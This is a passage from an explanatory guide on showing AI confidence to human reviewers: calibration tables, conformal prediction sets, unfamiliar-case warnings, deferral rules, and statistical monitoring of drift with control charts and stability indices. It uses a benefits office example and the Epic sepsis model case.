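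Many scores fail this test. Neural networks often scale their raw outputs to add up to 100%, which makes the results look like probabilities. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that this scaling does not make the numbers match how often the system is right.

### Checking calibration with a table

The example office can check calibration using a month of flags with their scores and outcomes. It groups the flags into bands by score, then compares each band's average score with the share of its flags that were correct.

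| Band | Flags | Average score | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top (80% or more) | 100 | 90% | 85 | 85% | 5 points |
| Middle (50% to 79%) | 150 | 60% | 90 | 60% | None |
| Bottom (below 50%) | 750 | 25% | 125 | 17% | 8 points |

The average gap, weighted by each band's share of the flags, is about 7 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. The gap in the top band could be chance, because 100 flags are too few to tell 85% from 90% reliably. The bottom band has 750 flags, and its gap is too large to be chance, so the system is overconfident there. The simplest fix is to show operators the measured share instead of the score.

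The outcomes have to come from evidence such as tax records and appeals. If the office counted a flag as right whenever an operator confirmed it, and operators tended to confirm high scores, even a bad model could look well calibrated.

A well-calibrated score can still be uninformative. A screen that showed "30 in 100" beside every flag would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between two flags. Calibration also doesn't show which flags within a band are wrong. Of the 100 people in the top band, 15 have done nothing wrong, and their scores look just like those of the other 85, so an operator can tell them apart only with evidence from outside the model, such as a payslip.

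The table also goes out of date. Suppose the 70 extra wrong flags a month caused by the spread of delivery work all fall in the top band. The band now has 170 flags, of which 85 are right, so the screen still shows "85 in 100" when the true figure is 50 in 100.

### Sharing out review time

The bakery worker with the false €0 income had a score of 34%, which is in the bottom band. An operator who sees only a flag to check this applicant's income would naturally start by looking for what the applicant did wrong. If the flag comes with the note "About 17 in 100 such flags are right", the operator can see that about five in six of these applicants have nothing wrong, so an innocent explanation is most likely.

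The office still can't release the whole bottom band unread. That would immediately pay 625 people whose applications have nothing wrong with them, but it would also let through 125 of the 300 applications that the system correctly flagged.

It can move time between bands instead. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 reviews take 500 hours a month. If the two-minute comparison of the recorded income with the payslip settles 215 of the flags in the bottom band, it saves about 100 hours. That is enough to add 30 minutes to every review in the middle band and 15 minutes to every review in the top band. The middle band gets the most extra time because the outcome is least predictable there. Reviews in the top band also need more time because an operator who expects a flag to be right takes longer to discover that it isn't.

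The label should use numbers, because people disagree about what words such as "likely" mean, and language models also differ in how they use them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the numbers that different models attach to such words, using 20 human studies as a benchmark, and found that "possible" varied most from model to model. However, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) warns that numbers can suggest more precision than a machine has, and that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread them. "About 17 in 100" is better than "16.7%" for both reasons. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) also recommends turning confidence into a suggested action where possible, for example "Compare the payslip first".

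### Whether people use confidence well

*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found only three studies that tested how AI systems should communicate confidence. Other research gives mixed results.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), confidence levels helped participants follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer in a quiz, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* describes a study in which clinicians made better diagnoses when they could see the AI's certainty, but did worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because of automation bias.

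How confident people feel is a poor guide to whether an uncertainty display works. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that users became less confident in their decisions when a scheduling tool's forecasts included uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did. Showing uncertainty can also raise trust. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians checked outlines that an AI had drawn on spine scans. Showing the AI's uncertainty raised their trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut the average review from 45 seconds to 39, but neither figure measures whether they caught more errors.

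People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated score, at least under ideal conditions. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answers about which colour had the most dots in a one-second animation. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants had only the AI's confidence score to judge whether it was right. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had judged it correctly.

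| Confidence scores | Judged correctly, first ten rounds | Judged correctly, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Scores that were consistently too high or too low did little lasting harm. People found reversed scores much harder to use, and 44% of those who saw them never learned to use them well. The example office can't count on its operators learning to adjust for even the first kind of error, because they rarely find out how a case ended, and certainly not within seconds. The office should correct the scores before operators see them.

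### Language models that sound sure

A language model's summary of a case file may include phrases that express confidence, even if nobody asked for a score. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports tests in which models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and were told to include a phrase showing how certain they were. When GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, used strong wording such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong about 15% of the time, with rates of 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, was wrong 49% of the time when it used strong wording.

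*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) also reports that the phrases a model uses to express confidence do not rank consistently from one set of questions to another. Answers marked "fairly certain" may be more accurate than those marked "very likely" in one subject and less accurate in the next. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, most models translated consistently between words and numbers for likelihood, but a few did no better than chance.

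Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones, so deleting the confident words would not be enough. Longer explanations can also mislead people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

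If the example office used a language model to write summaries, it would be dangerous for a summary to say "the applicant has clearly understated their income". Stating "the form shows €1,400 and the payroll feed shows €0", with links to both records, would give the operator something to check.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose the example office adds a model that suggests why a flagged applicant's income looks wrong: an out-of-date record, a one-off payment or undeclared work. The office wants the set to include the true cause at least 80% of the time.

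1. It takes nine past flags with known causes that the model did not see in training.
2. For each, it notes the probability that the model gave to the true cause. From highest to lowest, these are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%.
3. It takes the eighth figure, 30%, as the cut-off.
4. For each new flag, the screen shows every cause with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model assigns a probability of 85% to an out-of-date record, 10% to a one-off payment and 5% to undeclared work, the operator sees only the out-of-date record. If it assigns 48% to a one-off payment, 40% to undeclared work and 12% to an out-of-date record, the operator sees the first two.

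The method works because a new case of the same kind as the nine old ones is equally likely to take any of ten places in the ranking. In eight of those places, the model gives the true cause at least 30%, so the set includes it.

A set with two answers means the data are not enough to choose between them. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* interprets such sets this way for lung cancer patients, and recommends closer monitoring or more tests rather than a change of treatment. In the example office, the operator would ask the employer what the payment was for.

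Hullman and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on average, not for the individual case on the screen, and that the rate for some kinds of case can be well below the guaranteed one. The guarantee also assumes that old and new cases are interchangeable, so it no longer holds if the mix of applicants changes.

Nine past cases are far too few in practice. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a model that sorts images of colon tissue, aiming for a 90% hit rate. With ten cases, 19% of the calibrations gave a hit rate below 85%. The problem disappeared at 200 cases.

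A method can also meet its overall target while giving almost no indication of uncertainty. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) found that a standard method gave more than one answer for only 10 of 17,778 scan images and fell short of its target on the harder images. The opposite fault is giving too many answers. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets of answers reliably included the right class but often added classes that the experts considered unlikely.

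Across four cancer classification tasks in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the prediction set contained the right answer in 79.7% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong. But when a model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, the set may contain only that answer, and an operator would reasonably read that as certainty.

### Sets against single answers

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: recognising objects, identifying emotions in online comments or classifying names. People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with a fixed list of three answers, even though both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often. On two of the tasks, however, the model's top answer was more accurate than people with conformal sets. For emotions, the model was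 right 67% of the time, compared with 59% for people.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when images stop resembling those used to calibrate the model. In the study, 600 people labeled photographs, many of them distorted with blur, frost or snow. On easy distorted images, people who saw a single answer with its score were right 90% of the time, and people who saw a set of possible labels were right 80% of the time. On one group of hard distorted images, where the sets averaged 30 labels, accuracy was 17% with single answers and 45% with sets. People without any help got 24%, so the single answers made people less accurate. On the distorted images that were hardest for the method, where the sets had about 91 labels, people who saw sets did no better than people without help.

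Prediction sets can also help some groups more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 600 people classified photographs, biographies or voice recordings. Making the sets equally reliable for every group made the benefits less equal, because groups that were harder to classify got longer, less useful sets. An office should therefore compare the accuracy of final decisions across groups, as well as that of the sets.

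Some systems force people to choose from the set, which can improve their decisions. In a study by Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Players whose choices the AI had narrowed did about 30% better than players on their own, and slightly better than the AI. But a restriction can exclude the correct answer when a person would have chosen it alone, as *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) points out. The example office should let its operators choose a cause outside the set, since they have evidence that the model lacks.

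### Warning that a case is unfamiliar

A low confidence score and an unfamiliar case call for different responses. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. A regular wage with one unexplained deposit gives the example office's model conflicting evidence. An applicant with 14 small payments from delivery apps may be unlike anyone in the training data, which would leave the model with little evidence. The confidence score can still be high for an unfamiliar case like this.

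The software measures how far each application's inputs are from those of past applications and gives a warning when the distance exceeds a cut-off. The office chooses the cut-off, for example the distance that only one in 100 past applications exceeded. The warning should include the reason: "This applicant had 14 income payments last month. Almost all past applicants had fewer than six. Do not rely on the score."

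With that cut-off, the office would get about 100 warnings a month even if nothing changed. Most would probably concern applications that the system passed, so somebody has to open those as well. At 30 minutes each, 100 reviews would take 50 hours. The warnings would also mainly affect people with unusual lives, and a warning should not make them wait longer for their money.

The warning misses errors when the inputs look ordinary. Many applicants have no income, so the bakery worker's false €0 would not trigger it. A change in the benefit rules would not trigger it either, because the correct decision for the same income could change while the inputs still looked ordinary.

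When the population changes, warnings may become so common that operators stop reading them. For example, *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* describes how a model trained on scans from one large cancer centre can fail at a community hospital with different scanners and patients. A warning on every scan there would mean that the hospital should not be using the model.

### Handing a case to a person

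A hand-over rule determines which cases the system leaves to a person. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* describes the simplest version, in which the model decides a case if its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise passes it to a clinician. In the example office, the system could pay an application only if its score was clearly low and its inputs were familiar, and operators would handle the rest.

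A more ambitious rule learns from records of where people and the model each tend to go wrong. Such rules have usually assumed that human accuracy stays constant. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead proposes a rule that gives the AI more cases as the person tires and performs worse. This could leave the model to make its weakest decisions when nobody is fit to check them. Learned rules may also work poorly when conditions change. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared learned rules with rules based on uncertainty, using eye data that included cases unlike the training set. They concluded that rules based on uncertainty may be a promising choice.

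Developers often assume that when a system withholds a prediction, people decide as they would have without the system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 US clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, several of these or none. Some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. Others saw only the correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

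| Decisions where the AI was usually wrong | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI's predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. When the model showed no prediction for a disease, clinicians may have assumed that the patient did not have it, although they had all ticked a box to confirm that a missing prediction did not mean this. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had.

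These results are probably better than a real rule would achieve. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction, whereas a rule based on confidence would still show wrong predictions made with high confidence. Such a rule is especially risky for rare conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which holding back uncertain predictions harmed patients with under-represented conditions, even though overall calibration looked good.

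The example office should avoid a message like "no suggestion", which an operator could read as "no problem found". It could instead use "The system has not assessed this income. Compare it with the payslip", which gives the operator a task. The office would need to test whether this wording prevents the error that Jabbour and colleagues found.

### A one-page statement of limits

Operators also need to know where the system should not be used, which no single score can show. The provider's instructions may contain this information, but a caseworker needs it on one page. The example office's page might look like this, with an invented breakdown by type of income.

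| Heading | What operators read |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Picks out new applications for a closer look. A flag is not a finding of fraud. |
| Tested on | 10,000 new applications from one month, with outcomes from tax records and appeals. No renewals. |
| How often flags are right | Top band 85 in 100, middle band 60, bottom band 17. |
| Wrongly flagged, among people with nothing wrong | One employer: 430 of 8,600 (5 in 100). Several small incomes: 270 of 1,000 (27 in 100). |
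| Missed, among applications that needed action | One employer: 80 of 300 (27 in 100). Several small incomes: 20 of 100 (20 in 100). |
| Known failures | Treats missing payroll data as €0. Mistakes one-off payments for undeclared work. Does not read letters or payslips. |
| Do not use | For renewals, while the payroll feed is down, or after a change in benefit rules until the office has tested the system again. |
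| Contact and expiry | A named person and phone number. The page expires after three months. |

Without the line about testing, operators might assume that the system makes no errors, as the doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues probably did. One overall accuracy figure could not replace that line, because operators can't use it to work out which answers to accept. In the heart-sound experiment, a stated accuracy of 96% may have led people to doubt their own correct answers. In one of the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but their accuracy rose only from 37.0% alone to 49.8% with its answers.

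The error rates need to be separate for each group because averages hide the differences. Among people who have nothing wrong, the system flags 7 in 100 overall but 27 in 100 of those with several small incomes. The office should add rows for age, place of birth and other characteristics for which unequal treatment may be unlawful.

The page should also show how many cases each error rate is based on. If the office tested 60 applicants from a small group and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. To rule out a rate above 1%, it would need about 300 applicants without an error. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) reports this problem with medical images, where there were too few severe cases to support a 1% limit on serious errors even if the system had made none. For such a group, the page should read "too few cases to say".

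Operators working through ten flags a day won't remember the whole page, so the software should show each limit where it applies. If a manager does switch the system on for renewals, the operator should see "Not tested on renewals" in place of the score.

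## Monitoring all decisions together and setting alarms

The error rates on the example office's one-page statement hold only while the applicants, the data and the software stay much as they were during testing. Individual operators rarely notice when these change, as the heart-sound experiment showed, so the monitoring team has to check for changes across all 10,000 decisions a month.

### What to track

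The office needs to monitor some numbers that change soon after a fault and others that change later, because the earliest to change are usually the weakest evidence of whether decisions are right.

| What to track | What a change could mean | How soon it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, default or out-of-date inputs | A broken data feed | Minutes to a day |
| Mix of inputs, such as the share of applicants with several small incomes | Different applicants, or a different way of recording them | Days to weeks |
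| Flag rate | A data fault, a new threshold or drift | A day for a large fault, months for a small one |
| Override rate | Better or worse flags, or less careful operators | About a week |
| Flags and overrides by group | The system has become harder on some people | Weeks to months |
| Appeals and complaints | Wrong refusals, long waits | Weeks to months |
| Later outcomes, such as tax records | Wrong flags and wrong passes | Up to a year or more |

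Input checks take little effort to run. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists completeness, freshness and consistency as qualities to monitor. When the office's payroll feed failed in March, the software recorded every missing wage as €0, so a count of blank fields would have missed the failure. A freshness check, which compares the time of the latest payroll record with the current time, would have detected it that morning, as would a count of applicants with no income.

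The override rate is harder to interpret. The operators normally release 70% of flagged applications. If that falls to 50%, the flags may have improved, or the operators may have started confirming them without reading them. Appeals are also an incomplete measure of errors. If the office holds a payment for two weeks and then releases it, the applicant has no decision to appeal against, and nobody appeals against a wrong pass.

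### Outcomes that arrive late or changed

A bank that lends to 100 people with an average default risk of 5% expects five defaults within a year. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain why the bank can't check the prediction until the year is over. The example office has the same problem if it depends on annual tax records. In a year, a fault that added 50 wrong flags a week would hold up 2,600 payments.

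In the meantime, banks check whether their customers still resemble the people in the training data. Feature drift is a change in the inputs, such as more applicants doing delivery work. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, such as many small payments no longer being a sign of undeclared work. The office needs outcomes to measure concept drift.

Even feature drift can be misleading. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats people with several recent credit enquiries as risky. If a new lender checks everybody's credit for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

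Outcomes can also mislead because people act on predictions. One common definition of sepsis counts a patient as a case partly because a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts the doctor to do this, the patient may then count as a correctly predicted case. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured. Early treatment can have the opposite effect. The definition also requires signs of organ damage, so if treatment prevents the damage, a correct alert looks like a false alarm.

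In the example office, some applicants give up while their payment is on hold. The office should record these withdrawals as unknown outcomes. If it records them as correct flags, the system looks more accurate when honest applicants give up.

The cleanest evidence comes from running a system silently before anyone relies on it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital group Mass General Brigham did this in 2024. The software calculated sepsis scores every 15 minutes but did not show them to clinicians. Once a system is in use, the office can instead review a random sample of applications, whether or not the system flagged them. Only about one passed application in ninety is wrong, so at 30 minutes per review, finding one takes about 45 hours.

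### A control chart for the flag rate

A control chart helps to separate ordinary week-to-week variation in a count from a change that needs explaining. It plots the count over time, with a centre line at the normal value and a limit on each side. The limits usually lie three standard deviations from the centre, according to *What are Control Charts?*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST. The standard deviation measures how much the count typically varies by chance.

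The example office gets about 2,500 applications a week and expects the system to flag 10% of them, which is 250. For a proportion p in a sample of n cases, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives limits of p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n). The standard deviation of the weekly number of flags is √(2,500 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 15, so the limits are 205 and 295 flags. If nothing changes, about one week in 370 will fall outside these limits by chance, which is about one false alarm every seven years.

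Suppose a fault raises the flag rate from 10% to 12%. The office can then expect 300 flags a week, which is above the limit. But the count varies, so the chance that it crosses the limit in the first week is only about 60%. The chance that it does so at least once in the first two weeks is about 85%.

Each operator's weekly share rises from 50 flags to 60, or two more a day. Smaller counts vary more in proportion to their size, so the upper limit for one operator is 70. Even an operator who kept a personal chart would see the count exceed that limit in only about one week in 13.

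The weekly chart can miss a failure that lasts only one day. The March payroll failure added 40 wrong flags in a single day, which would bring that week's total to about 290, just inside the limit. A daily chart, with an expected count of 50 and a limit of 70, would show 90 that day, well over the limit. The office needs both charts, because the daily chart would detect the rise from 10% to 12% within a week only about one time in three.

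It should also treat a count below the lower limit as a warning. If the provider raised the threshold so that the system flagged only 600 applications a month, the weekly count would fall to about 150. The operators would not see the extra applications that were wrongly passed, but the chart would show that something had changed. *MOSS* (2026), which describes monitoring for search and recommendation systems, includes an alert for sudden improvement because a data problem is a more likely cause than a real improvement.

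These limits are reliable only if the mix of applicants is about the same every week. If many people apply when seasonal jobs end, the formula will produce false alarms each autumn, so the office should set its limits from its own past counts for that time of year.

### Catching slow changes

The spread of delivery work adds 70 wrong flags a month, or about 17 a week. This raises the expected weekly count to 267, still well below the limit of 295, and the count would take more than half a year on average to cross it. NIST therefore also advises looking for patterns. A long run of points above the centre line needs explaining even if none of them crosses a limit.

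A cumulative-sum chart does this systematically by adding up small excesses. Each week, the office's analyst takes the number of flags, subtracts 259 (a little more than the normal count), and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. Counts of 270, 264 and 275 would give totals of 11, 16 and 32. In a normal week the total tends to fall back towards zero. With an alarm set at 60, the chart would detect the change in delivery work after about eight weeks on average and would give a false alarm about once in 13 years.

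The alarm level strongly affects the number of false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) reports a test of cumulative-sum charts on clinical risk models, with 48 runs in which the researchers introduced a shift. At the lowest alarm level, the charts detected 41 of the shifts and gave 59 false alarms. At the highest, they detected 38 and gave 11. For most offices, missing three more shifts would be worth avoiding 48 false alarms, although the median detection also came two time windows later at the highest level.

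Counting flags separately for each group can expose a change even sooner. According to the one-page statement, people with several small incomes normally receive 350 of the 1,000 monthly flags. If all 70 extra flags went to this group, its monthly count would rise to 420 on average. The group's upper limit is about 405, so the count would have about a three-in-four chance of exceeding it in the first month.

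The analyst would have to chart the number of flags as well as the group's flag rate, because the number could rise while the rate stays the same if the group has grown. Overall averages can hide changes too. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that two shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, leaving the average risk unchanged.

### The population stability index

Banks often use a different measure, the population stability index, to check whether a mix of cases has changed. For each category, q is its earlier share and p is its current share:

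PSI = sum of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The index is zero if every share is the same as before. For the fault that raises the flag rate to 12%, the calculation is:

| Category | Earlier share (q) | Current share (p) | (p − q) × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.0036 |
| Passed | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.0004 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.004 |

*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality, gives a rule of thumb that an index below 0.1 indicates a very slight change and one above 0.2 a significant change. The index would not reach 0.1 until the flag rate rose to about 21%, which would double the operators' work.

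The rule of thumb does not account for the number of cases. A rise of two percentage points is weak evidence of a change among 100 applications and strong evidence among 2,500, but the index is 0.004 in both cases. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) extends earlier work that replaces the fixed cut-off with one based on the chi-square distribution. In this example, the analyst multiplies the index by 2,500 and gets about 10. If nothing had changed, a result above 9 would occur only about three times in 1,000, so the corrected index, like the control chart, indicates that something is wrong.

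With few cases, the fixed cut-off causes the opposite problem, false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with 14 inputs whose distribution had not changed. With a cut-off of 0.2, the index gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than one day on average with 250. With 50 cases a day, chance alone produces an index of about 0.18 for an input with ten categories.

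The index is still useful for inputs with many categories, such as income bands, as long as the cut-off depends on the number of cases. For the flag rate, the control chart is simpler and easier to explain to a manager.

### How many alarms are real

One weekly chart gives very few false alarms, but a monitoring team could easily have software checking 50 indicators every day, which makes 18,250 checks a year. If the indicators are independent, limits of three standard deviations give about 49 false alarms a year, and limits of two give about 830. If the office also has two real faults a year and each sets off one alarm, two of about 51 alarms are real with the wider limits, and two of about 832 with the narrower ones.

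| Indicators and limits | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50 daily, two standard deviations | 830 | 0.2% |
| 50 daily, three standard deviations | 49 | 4% |
| 10 weekly, three standard deviations | 1.4 | 59% |

With the first arrangement, an analyst would investigate about 400 alarms for each real fault, and would probably give up long before finding one. The last arrangement looks much better if its ten weekly indicators would catch both faults, but they might miss a failure that lasts a single day. The office should therefore keep a few daily checks on the inputs whose failure would do the most damage.

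Real indicators are not independent. A broken payroll feed would raise the number of zero incomes, the flag rate and eventually the override rate. The office should combine alarms that occur together into one. Otherwise, three people could end up investigating the same fault as if it were three separate problems.

Factories have the same problem. Bzik (2024), a statistician writing for the standards organisation ASTM, describes a machine that takes a measurement every four minutes. At 360 checks a day, the usual limits produce nearly one false alarm daily. Bzik recommends widening the limits until the number of false alarms is manageable, but keeping the limits well away from the level at which the process is known to fail.

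For the example office, limits of four standard deviations would cut the 49 false alarms to about one. But on the weekly flag chart, the chance of catching the rise to 12% in the first week would fall from six in ten to about one in four. Wider limits make sense for the many minor daily checks, and the usual limits for the few charts that matter most.

### Alerts that people ignore

*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, and in which 86% to 99% of alerts from clinical monitoring systems were false. An override does not prove that an alert was wrong, since clinicians who receive mostly false alerts may dismiss useful ones too. With 50 daily indicators and the usual limits, 96% of the example office's alarms would be false, which is within the range reported for clinical monitoring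 systems.

People can start to respond again if the alerts improve. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that gave clinicians at Penda's clinics a red alert when it found a serious concern. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with the last alert still red, about the same as in a comparison group without the tool's help. This suggests the clinicians who had the alerts saw them or acted on them only some of the time. After Penda made the tool more reliable and began deploying it actively, the rate fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. Because Penda made both changes at about the same time, it is unclear which helped more.

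The example office could use a similar measure for its own monitoring by counting the alarms that nobody has dealt with after a week. If that number grows, adding another indicator will probably make things worse.

### What an alarm should contain

An alarm that reads "PSI threshold exceeded, feature 17" is no use to a benefits manager. Each alarm should have a one-sentence description of the problem in plain language, a named owner and a first action the owner can take without a data scientist's help.

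| Plain sentence | Owner | First action |
|---|---|---|
| The payroll feed has sent no data since 9:10 today. | Data manager | Telephone the payroll service and warn the operators |
| The system flagged 300 applications last week. The normal range is 205 to 295. | Monitoring analyst | Compare the inputs with the previous week's and read 20 of the flagged applications |
| The system flagged only 150 applications last week. | Monitoring analyst | Ask the provider whether it changed the model or the threshold |
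| People with several small incomes received 420 flags last month. The normal maximum is 405. | Benefits manager | Have a caseworker review a sample for a shared innocent explanation |

Reading 20 applications takes about ten hours. Operators can spend that long on an alarm that is probably real, but not on every alarm if there are 830 a year.

Alarms also need different levels of urgency. *MOSS* uses a warning level and a critical level, and runs two checks. One compares the latest results with those from the past seven days to catch sudden faults. The other compares the past seven days with the past 30 to catch gradual decline. In the example office, a warning could wait for the analyst's weekly meeting, while a critical alarm would interrupt somebody's work.

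Some events should prompt a review even when no statistical limit has been crossed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which concerns AI "judges" that check the output of other clinical AI, proposes a review whenever a known failure reappears or somebody reports serious harm. It also proposes using cumulative-sum charts to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge on randomly chosen cases. Similarly, the example office could have a second caseworker review a random sample of decisions each week, and could chart the disagreements.

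### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic patient records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Epic had reported good results from three sites, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5.

The University of Michigan's 2021 evaluation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases while giving alerts for 18% of hospital stays. Its area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Doctors had already begun timely treatment for many of the patients with sepsis whom it did identify. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified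 only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

Part of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Later evaluations mostly support the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and got 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

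The Michigan evaluation covered stays up to October 2019, so the model was performing poorly before the pandemic. But the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported that there were too many, in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and other hospitals, with at most one per patient per day.

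| Days since the hospitals' first Covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine weeks up to day 6 | 10,153 | 921 | 9.1% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |

A control chart of the share of patients with an alert, based on the first nine weeks, would have had an upper limit of about 10.3%. The share exceeded that limit in the week from day 7 to day 13, at least a week before Michigan acted. The number of alerts was normal that week because the hospitals were emptying, and it barely exceeded its own limit a week later. These figures combine all 24 hospitals. A single hospital's figures vary more, and at some smaller hospitals the share did not rise in the same way.

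The nurses noticed the problem because it made more work for them. A fault that made the model miss more patients would have produced fewer alerts, and the nurses would have had much less reason to report it.

It is still not certain that the model got worse in 2020. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and argue that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They attribute the higher share of alerts to the cancellation of planned operations, which left sicker patients in the hospitals, and add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short. The hospital therefore had good reason to switch the model off even without certainty that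 it had got worse.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. However, at a threshold where the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours.

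Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the total number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss far too many patients.

In the silent test at Mass General Brigham, the results depended heavily on how sepsis was defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 visits. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that changed its definition halfway through the year could therefore see a large change on its charts even though the model had not changed.

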